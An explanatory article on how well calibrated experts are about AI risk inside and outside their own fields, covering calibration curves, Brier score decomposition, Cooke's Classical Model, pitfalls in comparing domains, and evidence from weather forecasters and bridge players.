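# How well calibrated are experts about the risks of AI, inside and outside their own domain?

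## What does it mean for an expert to be calibrated?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated. Psychologists have studied calibration in clinical psychologists, bridge players and weather forecasters, among others.

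Calibration matters for AI because the events that most worry risk analysts have not happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, security and risk. It points out that actuaries can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Analysts fill much of the gap by asking experts for probabilities. Whether we should believe those numbers depends partly on how closely the experts' stated confidence matches how often they are right.

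*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the formal definition. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that turn out true equals the probability the person assigned to them, for every probability the person uses. Calibration is a property of a person's judgements over a whole set of questions, so one failed forecast at 70% doesn't show that someone is miscalibrated. Three in ten such forecasts should fail. But if someone gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them are true, that person is clearly miscalibrated.

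### Calibration without knowledge

A person can be calibrated and know almost nothing. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with a place where it rains on every odd day and is dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because rain falls on all of the 100% days, none of the 0% days and half of the 50% days. Only the first, who has spotted the pattern, helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. The second just states the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall.

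The second forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. This is called resolution in the scoring literature, and Foster and Hart measure a closely related property they call refinement.

A forecaster can also be informative but poorly calibrated. If an event happens on every odd day and never on even days, a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days distinguishes the days perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities. This is much easier to correct than a forecast of 50% every day, because anyone with the forecaster's record can learn to read 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. No relabelling can help the forecaster who always says 50%, since that forecast doesn't distinguish one day from another. But the correction requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, and there is none for AI catastrophes.

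Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which shows that a mechanical procedure can produce forecasts guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, without using any meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should face a test that also measures discrimination, and they recommend the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. They still consider calibration a useful property of a forecast.

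The value of a base-rate forecast depends on what the listener already knows. An official who doesn't know how often companies suffer serious break-ins learns a good deal from an adviser who always quotes the average rate, while an insurer who already has the figure learns nothing. *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, a paper about a decision maker who consults an expert on a single event, suggests more generally that calibration and refinement cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker.

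### Overconfidence

People are overconfident when they state probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for what they know. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' example, a person is overconfident if 70% of the statements they consider 80% likely come true, and underconfident if 95% do.

The word "overconfident" can mislead when the events are unlikely. Someone who gives a 1% chance to accidents that happen 5% of the time is overconfident, because they are too sure that nothing will go wrong. An analyst who gives the same accidents a 20% chance is also miscalibrated, but she overestimates the risk, and her probabilities are too high without being too extreme. Calling an expert overconfident therefore doesn't by itself show whether they have overestimated or underestimated a risk.

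Many of the quantities in risk work are amounts, such as the yearly number of attacks or the cost of each, and experts estimate them by giving a range. If an expert is calibrated, the true value should fall outside her 98% ranges about 2% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues found a nearly universal bias towards ranges that are too narrow, with 20 to 50% of true values falling outside them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor in a risk, then combine the answers by simulation. If those ranges are too narrow, the final estimate will tend to look more certain than it should. A very wide range, such as "between nothing and a trillion dollars" for the cost of a cyberattack, will almost always contain the true value but is too vague to be useful.

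### Where one domain ends and another begins

Calling an expert calibrated means little unless we specify the questions, because an expert can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on particular subjects. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 100 statements, 50 about software and 50 about biology. If 45 of the software statements and 25 of the biology statements turn out to be true, she is perfectly calibrated overall, since 70 of the 100 were true. But she was underconfident about software, where 90% were true, and overconfident about biology, where 50% were.

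A domain is a class of questions that share subject matter, evidence and feedback (finding out how one's earlier judgements turned out). A domain expert is a person with specialist knowledge of a question's subject. A person can meet this definition without a record of good forecasts, and Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) warn in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that status may have little to do with skill at the particular judgement being made.

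The obvious way to define an expert's domain is by subject matter, but even then people define it loosely. Wright and colleagues discuss a well-known 1985 experiment in which 15 professional "experts" judged the riskiness of 30 hazards, including nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans. They doubt that anyone could have had real expertise in all of these, which would mean that "risk" was not a real domain of expertise.

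Even within a single subject, an expert's calibration can depend on the form of the question and the evidence behind it. Life underwriters judge the danger of illnesses and accidents when they decide whether to insure people. Wright and colleagues asked a group of them for the probability that a given event kills a person at all, and the probability that it kills a person to whom it has already happened. The chief underwriter said that the second kind of judgment captured the essence of his daily work. The first was unusual even for the professionals. The unit of the answer can also matter. In another experiment, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

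Slow feedback also limits calibration. An underwriter who accepts a bad risk may not find out for 20 years. Wright and colleagues report that trainees are meanwhile marked on how closely their judgements resemble those of their seniors, which measures agreement rather than accuracy about death rates. For major nuclear hazards, there may be no feedback at all.

Wright and colleagues group these considerations under two terms. Ecological validity is the degree to which a task lies within the expert's professional experience and uses a familiar measure. Learnability is the degree to which good judgement in the task can be learned, given the available data, models and feedback. A task can rate high on the first and low on the second, as with the underwriters' usual work, which is entirely within their experience but hard to learn from.

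Whether a question about AI falls within an expert's domain depends heavily on how the domain is defined. Suppose a researcher predicts every few months how new models will score on standard tests, and quickly learns whether she was right. The chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 resembles her usual questions in subject matter, but differs in evidence, time horizon and feedback. The claim that calibration stays within a domain can be tested only if the domain is defined before the results are in. Otherwise, someone defending the claim could attribute every failure to an unfamiliar domain and every success to a familiar one.

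### The links in a judgement about AI risk

"How likely is AI to cause a disaster?" combines several questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that a system's capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly divides the problem of misuse into what the system can do, who might exploit it, what they would do with it and how much damage to expect.

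Murray and colleagues quote a compact version from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The last factor covers both whether defences fail and how much harm follows if they do. Separating these gives four links, shown here for a cyberattack.

| Link | Example of a question | Who is likely to know | Feedback |
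|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the system find unknown flaws in widely used software? | AI researchers, people who test models | Test results, often quickly |
| Use | How many groups will try this, and how often? | Analysts of crime and intelligence | Patchy, since attackers hide |
| Failure of defences | Will the attack get past the target's security? | Security engineers | Incident records that seldom note whether AI was involved |
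| Harm | What will a successful attack cost? | Insurers, economists | Loss figures that differ widely between sources |

The comments on incident records and losses follow Jackson and colleagues.

The division matters because an AI researcher could be very well calibrated on the link she studies and still be wrong about the overall risk by a factor of five. Suppose she estimates a 90% chance that the capability exists, a 20% chance that someone then misuses it and a 10% chance that defences then fail. Her estimate for a successful attack is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.8%. If the capability is actually certain to exist, the chance rises to 2%. If instead the true chance that defences fail is 50%, it rises to 9%.

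Breaking up the question doesn't fix this by itself. Multiplying the parts keeps an estimate coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability, but a judge can be coherent and still be wrong. Wright and colleagues compare such a judge to a metre rule that is 99 cm long. In one of their earlier experiments, probabilities they calculated from people's answers to simpler questions were no better calibrated than the same people's direct answers.

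Each link can be divided further. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift, the improvement in attackers' performance caused by access to an AI system. AI may make each attack more likely to succeed, allow more attacks, or let attackers target larger and better defended victims. An engineer who has spent years testing company networks for weaknesses has grounds for an opinion on the first, but less basis for estimating how many more attacks criminals will launch.

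The right expert also depends on the scenario. The "use" link is about people and their motives when the worry is misuse, but about the system's own tendencies when the worry is loss of control, because the system itself would be using the ability. Skill at building or testing models is more relevant for loss of control, but Wisakanto and colleagues caution that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not easily reveal a system's propensity to use its abilities towards a goal, and can establish only a lower bound on what the system can do.

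Some questions span two links and need both kinds of knowledge. The experts in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) came from cybersecurity. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), they saw increasingly difficult benchmark tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. A security specialist knows the step, but how far success on benchmark tasks carries over to it is partly a question about AI. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both the risk domain and AI, and that such people are rare.

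An "AI expert" may train models, test them, or study their effects on crime or medicine. These are different domains, and a good record in one does not automatically count as a record in the others.

Superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate short-term forecasts, might help with the shortage. Some of the workshop's participants thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted they could do so on questions as technical and new as those about AI. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can usefully judge, for example, how much a given capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

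### Two hypotheses

That disagreement reflects two views of where calibration comes from. The central hypothesis is that people become calibrated by judging the same kind of question repeatedly and learning the answers, and that the skill doesn't transfer to other kinds of question. Wright and colleagues hold something close to the first part, that experts can give valid probabilities when the task fits their experience and is learnable. The second part is a stronger claim. If it is true, neither a virologist's excellent record on laboratory results nor a machine-learning researcher's record on test scores is a reason to trust their probability that an AI system will help someone start an epidemic.

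The main rival view is that calibration is partly a general skill or trait. Some people may be better than others at noticing how much they don't know, across subjects. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), who trained people to state probabilities, noticed that about a third already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. If this view is right, it makes sense to look for well-calibrated people in any subject where there are records, and to give their opinions on AI risk some extra weight.

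A forecaster's skill may carry over only partly to a new subject. She might stay calibrated, because she still avoids extreme probabilities and misplaced certainty, but lose her discrimination, because she has no idea which of two dangers is more likely.

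## How is calibration measured and compared between domains?

To tell whether calibration carries over from one domain to another, researchers have to measure it the same way in both. For yes-or-no questions, they compare the stated probabilities with the outcomes, usually by drawing a calibration curve or calculating the calibration part of the Brier score. For amounts, such as costs or numbers of cases, they check how often the true value falls inside the expert's ranges. All these measures depend on the questions as well as the expert, so a difference in scores between two domains may come entirely from the questions.

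### Calibration curves and the Brier score

A calibration curve is a graph of what a person predicted against what happened. The analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots each group as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of forecasts that came true on the vertical axis. Zhu and Ebert call this a reliability diagram in their guidance on checking forecasts. The points for a perfectly calibrated person lie on the diagonal. If the points for high probabilities fall below the diagonal and those for low probabilities fall above it, the person is overconfident.

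Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events an 80% chance, and 30 of them happen. She gives another 50 events a 20% chance, and 10 of them happen. On her calibration curve, the point at 20% is on the diagonal because 20% of those events happened, but the point at 80% is well below it because only 60% of those events happened. She is well calibrated about the events she considers unlikely and overconfident about those she considers likely.

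The Brier score condenses the same record into one number. Each 80% forecast that came true adds (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and each one that didn't adds 0.8², or 0.64. The 20% forecasts add 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't. The total over 100 forecasts is 22, so the Brier score is 0.22.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this average has three components:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

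| Component | What it measures | Calculation for this forecaster | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Gap between stated probabilities and observed shares (lower is better) | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² | 0.02 |
| Resolution | Distance of each group's observed share from the overall base rate (higher is better) | 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | Unpredictability of the events for someone who knows only the base rate | 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) | 0.24 |

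So 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Confusingly, a high "reliability" value means poor calibration. Resolution is the discrimination described earlier.

Someone who gave every event a 40% chance would have scored 0.24, so this forecaster did only slightly better than the base rate. If she had said 60% instead of 80%, her reliability term would have been zero and her score 0.20.

Comparing only total Brier scores can misidentify which forecaster is better calibrated. In *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, Nane and Cooke (2023) imagine two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days, each spreading their forecasts evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given a 15% chance, and so on. The second is badly calibrated, because it never rains on the days given less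 than a 50% chance and always rains on the rest. Yet the second forecaster's Brier score is about 0.08, against 0.17 for the first (lower is better), because the second's forecasts perfectly separate wet days from dry ones.

Nane and Cooke also consider an expert who says 50% before each of 100 coin tosses. Her Brier score is 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Splitting the score into uncertainty and miscalibration distinguishes the two cases, because the whole 0.25 is uncertainty with 50 heads and miscalibration with 100.

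The split is less trustworthy with few forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance. On average eight will happen, but often six, seven or nine will, and any departure from eight adds to the reliability term. With ten forecasts, chance alone adds 0.016 on average, almost as much as the whole reliability term in the example above. With 50 forecasts it adds about 0.003. An expert who has answered 10 questions in one domain and 50 in another will therefore tend to look worse calibrated in the first, even if she is equally well calibrated in both. Chance inflates the resolution term too. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* explains that the usual calculation overestimates how well a forecaster could score if her calibration were corrected.

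The result also depends on how analysts group the forecasts. People usually give a range of probabilities, so analysts usually round them into bins, such as every 5 or 10 percentage points. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) tested both widths on forecasts from a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. The narrower bins raised one system's miscalibration and discrimination terms by about 0.02 each, while the gap in miscalibration between the two best systems was only about 0.01. Analysts comparing two domains should at least use the same bins in both.

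A Brier score also depends on which version of the formula a study uses. Merkle and Hartman add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they count the error on a yes-or-no question twice, once for "yes" and once for "no". On their scale, the forecaster above would score 0.44.

### Scoring ranges

When the answer is an amount, an expert can describe her uncertainty with quantiles. For example, she might give a 5% chance that a cyberattack will cost less than $1 million, a 50% chance that it will cost less than $4 million and a 95% chance that it will cost less than $30 million. Her 90% range is then $1 million to $30 million. The hit rate is the share of true values that fall inside such ranges.

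Hit rates are easy to understand, but they don't capture some errors. For example, if nine of ten true costs fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, her hit rate is exactly right, even if all ten of her median estimates were too low.

Roger Cooke's statistical accuracy score can detect this. It is part of his Classical Model (1991), a method for testing experts and combining their estimates. The analyst asks experts questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Over ten questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

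Suppose the true values actually fall 2, 3, 3 and 2. The analyst measures the mismatch between the observed shares (s) and the expected shares (p) with a quantity from information theory:

I = sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four bins

Here I = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.45), or about 0.311. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 20 × 0.311, or about 6.2. Cooke's method then uses the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often chance would produce a figure at least that large. The probability is about 10%, so the expert's score is 0.10.

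That score is a p-value. If each true value had the stated chances of falling in the four bins, and the questions were independent, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in ten. This doesn't mean the expert has a 10% chance of being calibrated. A score near 1 means the observed numbers are close to the expected ones, and a score near 0 means chance would rarely produce such a mismatch. The expert whose true costs were all above her middle estimates, nine inside her ranges and one beyond, would score about 0.003 even though her hit rate was perfect.

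Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give a rough illustration of calibration using an expert's 90% ranges for ten quantities. If each true value really had a 90% chance of falling inside its range, the probability of at least seven falling outside would be about 1 in 110,000. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers tend to think that "calibrating" an expert means adjusting her answers, as one would adjust an instrument.

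Colson and Cooke also explain why the score doesn't include the size of an error in the original units. An average of errors in bacterial counts and errors in micrograms of nitrogen would be meaningless. Counting bins avoids this problem, so the score is convenient for comparing domains with very different quantities.

The calibration score doesn't measure whether an expert's ranges are narrow enough to be useful. The Classical Model has a separate information score for that, which Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Analysts can then use the two scores to decide how much weight to give each expert.

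### How little ten questions can show

A typical study uses ten test questions. Nane and Cooke collected 49 studies with 526 experts, of which 21 used exactly ten questions and the rest used between 7 and 21. Nane and Cooke warn that the chi-square approximation is not very good for so few questions, and that the score can detect only large differences between experts.

In the example above, a single answer could have changed the result. If one more true value had fallen outside the expert's ranges, so that the bins held 3, 3, 2 and 2, her score would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.014, which is below the 0.05 that many statisticians treat as the threshold for a notable result.

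Simple hit rates can also fail to reveal serious overconfidence when an expert answers only ten questions. A calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss four or more of ten true values only about 1% of the time, so four misses are a fair sign of overconfidence. But an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time would still miss three or fewer about two times in three, and her overconfidence would go unnoticed.

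Asking more questions makes overconfidence easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts whose 90% ranges were 65% as wide as they should have been, so they would contain about 71% of true values. With 30 independent questions, 65% of these experts had calibration scores below 0.05. That share fell to 23% when the ranges were 80% of the right width. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Robert Clemen's estimate that the method probably needs more than ten questions to work well, but notes that each extra question takes experts' time.

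Analysts can't directly compare scores from tests of different lengths, because the scoring becomes stricter with more questions. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and the true values fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 across the four intervals. The proportions are the same as in the ten-question example, but her score is now 0.006 instead of 0.10. If the ten questions came from her own field and the twenty from another, a reader could wrongly conclude that she was much worse calibrated outside her field. Some software lets analysts rescale the longer test to count as a shorter one, and a comparison between domains needs an adjustment like this.

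### The comparison that the claim requires

To test whether good calibration in one domain carries over to another, the same people have to answer questions in both. If AI researchers were well calibrated about benchmark scores and doctors were poorly calibrated about epidemics, the difference might come from the groups' training, temperament or experience with probabilities. The questions should also have the same format and concern events about equally far in the future.

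The best way to compare calibration between domains is to recruit experts from both fields and give all of them both sets of questions. With only one group, researchers can't tell whether a gap comes from the experts' domain or from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose 85% of true values fall inside AI researchers' 90% ranges on AI questions, but only 65% on questions about epidemics. If the figures for epidemiologists are 80% and 60%, both groups do 20 points worse on epidemics, probably because those questions are harder for everyone. If calibration is tied to the domain, each group should have an advantage on its own subject.

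The study also needs enough resolved questions (ones whose answers are now known). Suppose an expert's true hit rate is 90% in their own domain and 75% elsewhere, a gap large enough to matter. With ten questions in each domain, the chance error in the measured gap (one standard error) is about 17 percentage points, larger than the gap itself. With 100 independent questions in each, it falls to about 5 points.

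Recruiting more experts only partly makes up for asking too few questions. If forty experts answer the same ten questions about epidemics, one unexpected outbreak can make all forty wrong on the same three questions. We would learn a lot about the experts' calibration on those ten questions, but much less about their calibration on epidemics in general. Estimates of chance error should account for the choice of questions as well as the choice of experts.

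Finally, the analyst must test whether experts' miscalibration differs between domains by more than chance would produce. This means calculating each expert's miscalibration in both domains, subtracting one from the other, and testing the average difference. This is better than reporting that experts "passed" in their own field and "failed" in another, because an expert who scores 0.10 in their own field and 0.014 elsewhere may have missed just one more answer, as in the example above.

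A direct test can also find a difference that is not apparent from separate results. Merkle and Hartman compared the two best forecasting systems in their tournament data over many random relabellings of the possible answers. The 90% intervals for the two systems' discrimination overlapped, but the two figures tended to rise and fall together, and the interval for the difference between them, from 0.003 to 0.050, excluded zero. The interval for the difference in miscalibration ran from −0.009 to 0.038, so the data did not clearly separate the systems on calibration.

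### What can imitate domain specificity

The most familiar problem with comparing calibration between domains is the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her answers on average, whatever the subject. If she gets 80% right in her own field and 65% right in another, she will look well calibrated in the first and overconfident in the second. The gap might have disappeared if the questions from the other field had been as easy for her.

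Psychologists disagree about how much of the hard-easy effect is real. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in 2000 that it almost disappears once researchers correct for several statistical artefacts. One artefact comes from the ends of the confidence scale. Someone who is right every time can't state more than 100% confidence, so any error in her confidence will look like underconfidence. The choice of questions also matters, because a researcher who picks surprising facts for a quiz will catch people out more often than one who draws questions at random from a subject.

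To compare calibration between domains, analysts usually match the two sets of questions for difficulty. They should measure difficulty on a separate group of people with similar training, because choosing questions after seeing the experts' own answers could itself create the result. They can also include easy and hard questions from both domains and compare questions of similar difficulty.

But matching questions for difficulty changes what a study measures. Questions outside an expert's field are normally harder for her, and she may be poorly calibrated there because she doesn't notice how much harder they are. A study with matched questions can show whether experience in a field improves calibration beyond the effect of knowing the facts. An official deciding whether to believe a machine-learning researcher about epidemics needs to know how well calibrated she is on the questions she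 will actually face, so the unmatched gap is more relevant to him. A good study would report the calibration gap both with and without matching.

Inconsistency can produce a similar pattern. Suppose an expert correctly judges that each of a large group of events has a 70% chance, but writes down 60% for half of them and 80% for the rest, more or less at random. About 70% of each half will happen, so she will look underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 80%, although her underlying judgement was right. Wright and colleagues cite a sizeable literature showing that such random error can explain much of the observed miscalibration, but not all of it. If experts are less consistent on unfamiliar subjects, noise may cause part of their apparent overconfidence there, and averaging several answers from the same person might reduce it.

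Differences in base rates also distort comparisons between domains, especially comparisons of whole Brier scores. If 5% of events happen in one domain and 50% in another, a forecaster who always predicts the base rate scores 0.0475 in the first and 0.25 in the second. She is equally well calibrated in both, and the scores differ only because of the uncertainty term, so researchers should compare the reliability terms instead.

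Even the reliability term can mislead. An expert who gives almost every danger a 10% chance will look well calibrated in a field where 10% of them materialise, and badly calibrated where 40% do. Her good result in her own field may owe more to the base rate there than to skill. One check is whether her probabilities rise and fall with the base rate across groups of questions within that field.

When the questions are very mixed, the base rate may be unclear. Merkle and Hartman's tournament included questions on elections, financial markets and disease. Some asked whether something would happen, while others asked which of several outcomes would occur, and the order of the answers was often arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman therefore shuffled the answers many times and averaged the results, which pushes the base rate for yes-or-no questions towards 50%. They acknowledge that this gives "calibration"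 a more general meaning, no longer tied to any particular sort of event. But when "the accident happens" and "the accident doesn't happen" are interchangeable, the analyst can't see whether an expert tends to overestimate or underestimate danger. A study of risk judgements should therefore define "yes" as the harmful outcome in both domains.

Regression to the mean can create an apparent gap between domains when researchers select experts for their good results. Suppose 100 equally skilled experts each answer ten questions in their own field, and a researcher picks the ten with the best scores. Those ten were mostly lucky, so they will probably do worse on the next set of questions, whatever its subject. If that set comes from another field, the drop will look like a failure to transfer their skill. Researchers can avoid this problem by retesting the chosen experts on new questions from their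 own field and using the second score in the comparison.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes tournaments in which the top 2% of participants each year became superforecasters. Their accuracy improved the following year, which suggests that they had at least some skill, because it should have declined if they had merely been lucky. However, the organisers had also placed them in elite teams, so better working conditions may account for part of the improvement.

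Correlated questions are a less obvious but serious problem. Calleo examined a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 test questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A worldwide surge in attacks could have pushed all eight answers above the experts' middle estimates. An expert who gives a sensible range for each question can still score very badly if one surprise affects them all. The same would apply if AI researchers were tested on their predictions of how next year's models would score on ten benchmarks, since one unexpected advance in training could raise all ten scores.

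Calleo's simulations show that the usual score can mislead when questions are correlated. With independent questions, about 5% of calibrated experts should score below 0.05. With fairly strong correlation, 10% did so on a test of 10 questions, 26% on 30 questions and 62% on 100. The share rose with test length because the score is calculated as if each new question were independent evidence, when most of that evidence repeated what earlier questions had shown. In the political violence study, Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 8 to 15.

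Another of Calleo's results matters even more for comparisons between domains. An expert who knows a lot about each question can anticipate much of what the questions have in common, so her remaining errors are less correlated than those of a less informed expert, even one whose ranges are wide enough to be perfectly calibrated. In one simulation with 20 questions, the test was equivalent to about 14 independent questions for well-informed experts and only about 10 for calibrated generalists, so the usual score penalised the generalists most. An expert who answers questions outside her field may be less informed but still calibrated, and correlated questions would make her look poorly calibrated too.

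Calleo proposes ways to correct the score for correlation, but they can't recover information that the questions never contained. In the simulations with fairly strong correlation, a valid test with 30 questions could detect about 34% of overconfident experts, down from 65%. If every true value is higher than an expert predicted, no correction to a single set of answers can show whether she tends to guess low or the year was unusual. Questions from several periods, with different causes behind them, would help distinguish these explanations.

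Correlation between questions may also affect the published scores of experts in general. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 studies and found that 75% were below 0.05. Since about ten questions can detect only large errors, this suggests severe miscalibration, unless many of the questions were correlated. If the questions carried only half as much information as the same number of independent questions would, the share would fall to 53%. That is still far above the 5% expected from calibrated experts, so this much correlation could not explain the poor results by itself.

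The last problem is that some questions resolve sooner than others. Merkle and Hartman mention a question on whether China and North Korea would have a substantial military conflict in 2014. That question could close before the end of the year only if a conflict began. Now suppose an expert gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and 30 of them will happen. After two years, perhaps six have happened and the other 94 questions are still open. An analyst who scored only the resolved questions would find that all of her 30% forecasts came true, and would conclude that she badly underestimates such events. In a field where every question has a one-year deadline, all the questions would have resolved by then, and the same expert would look well calibrated. Analysts can avoid this error by waiting for the deadline and scoring every question in the original set.

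Waiting for outcomes is practical only for questions with short deadlines, which are not typical of their domain. They tend to concern things that someone already measures regularly, so good calibration on them may not extend to questions in the same field that take longer to resolve. Wright and colleagues conclude that when events are too far off to check, the analyst can only make sure that the expert's probabilities are coherent.

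## Do experts become calibrated on the questions they judge repeatedly?

Some do, including weather forecasters and leading bridge players, whose stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen. Many doctors, lawyers and political experts have judged similar questions for years and remain badly calibrated, so repetition alone is not enough. The well-calibrated groups also find out quickly and repeatedly whether they were right. Most of the evidence compares different people rather than following the same people as they gain experience, so it can show which working conditions go with good calibration, but not that practice caused it.

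The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decisions, describes well-calibrated people as rare and gives weather forecasters, bridge players and superforecasters as examples. Superforecasters answer questions on many subjects, so weather forecasters and bridge players are better evidence of how repeatedly judging one kind of question affects calibration.

### Weather forecasters

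The US National Weather Service has published percentage chances of rain nationwide since 1965. For *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975), Winkler and Murphy asked 14 of its forecasters in St. Louis for several different rain probabilities on each shift over one winter, and collected 771 sets of answers.

For one question, the forecasters estimated what they usually did, the average chance of rain at a single point in the area. Their average answer was within 0.2 percentage points of the average frequency of rain at 20 gauges. The calibration curve was also close to the diagonal, so the accurate average didn't come from large errors cancelling out. The forecasters were slightly underconfident, giving probabilities a little too high when rain was unlikely and a little too low when it was likely.

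The forecasters also estimated the probability of rain at one or more of the 20 gauges, which was not part of their routine. Their estimates averaged 24.0%, but rain fell at one or more gauges in 33.2% of the periods. In 89% of cases they repeated their highest probability for any single gauge. In another 8% they gave a lower figure, which is incoherent because rain at one or more gauges can't be less likely than rain at a particular gauge.

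A lack of feedback on the second question is a plausible explanation. The Weather Service normally recorded rain at only one official gauge, so forecasters had years of results for the first question and few, if any, for the second. They may also have confused the two questions. In a survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. Winkler and Murphy had printed the definitions on the answer sheets, but some forecasters may still have answered from habit. In either case, forecasters who were well calibrated on a question they answered daily were not well calibrated on a closely related question about the same rain in the same city.

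Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, ran a similar experiment in Denver with four forecasters who had an average of 26 years' experience. Two of them gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the next high or low temperature. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the true temperature 45.5% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73.5% of the time. The ranges were also informative, since the 50% ranges averaged about 6°F wide, compared with 15°F for ranges based only on the previous five years' temperatures.

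The other two forecasters received ranges of a fixed width, 5°F or 9°F, centred on their own middle estimate, and gave the probability that the temperature would fall inside. On average they gave 60% for the 5°F ranges and 80% for the 9°F ranges, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time. The question format may have caused this overconfidence, but different people used each method, so the forecasters themselves could also explain the difference.

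Even the two forecasters who did well were less reliable when forecasting further ahead. Their 50% ranges for temperatures 24 hours away contained only 39% of the true values, and their 75% ranges only 67%. These ranges were barely wider than their ranges for 12 hours ahead. With 66 forecasts, chance could account for some of the shortfall, but Murphy and Winkler thought the forecasters had not allowed for the extra uncertainty of the longer forecast.

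These experiments were small, but Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on other American programmes, experimental and routine, and concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

### Bridge players

In bridge, two pairs of players bid against each other, and the pair that wins the bidding commits to taking a certain number of tricks. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren published two experiments in which tournament players estimated, after the bidding, the chance that this pair would succeed. The expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

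This comparison is useful because both groups did the same task. Amateurs also play hand after hand and see each result within minutes, so their feedback is nearly ideal.

In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated the amateur experiment at four tournaments in Warsaw, with 190 players and 2,318 forecasts. Declarers succeeded with about 40% of the contracts that players had called impossible or very unlikely, but only about 75% of those that players had called certain or almost certain. The amateurs' probabilities were somewhat informative but much too extreme.

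Krawczyk and Wilamowski also tested whether the players simply weren't trying. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen players each received a fixed prize of 100 złoty (about €23). At the other two, the prize depended on the accuracy of the player's forecasts and could reach 200 złoty. Paying for accuracy made no detectable difference. If wishful thinking were the main problem, declarers would have forecast more optimistically than their opponents, but they didn't. The prizes were small, however, and covered a single tournament, so the experiment doesn't show what years of reward for accuracy would do.

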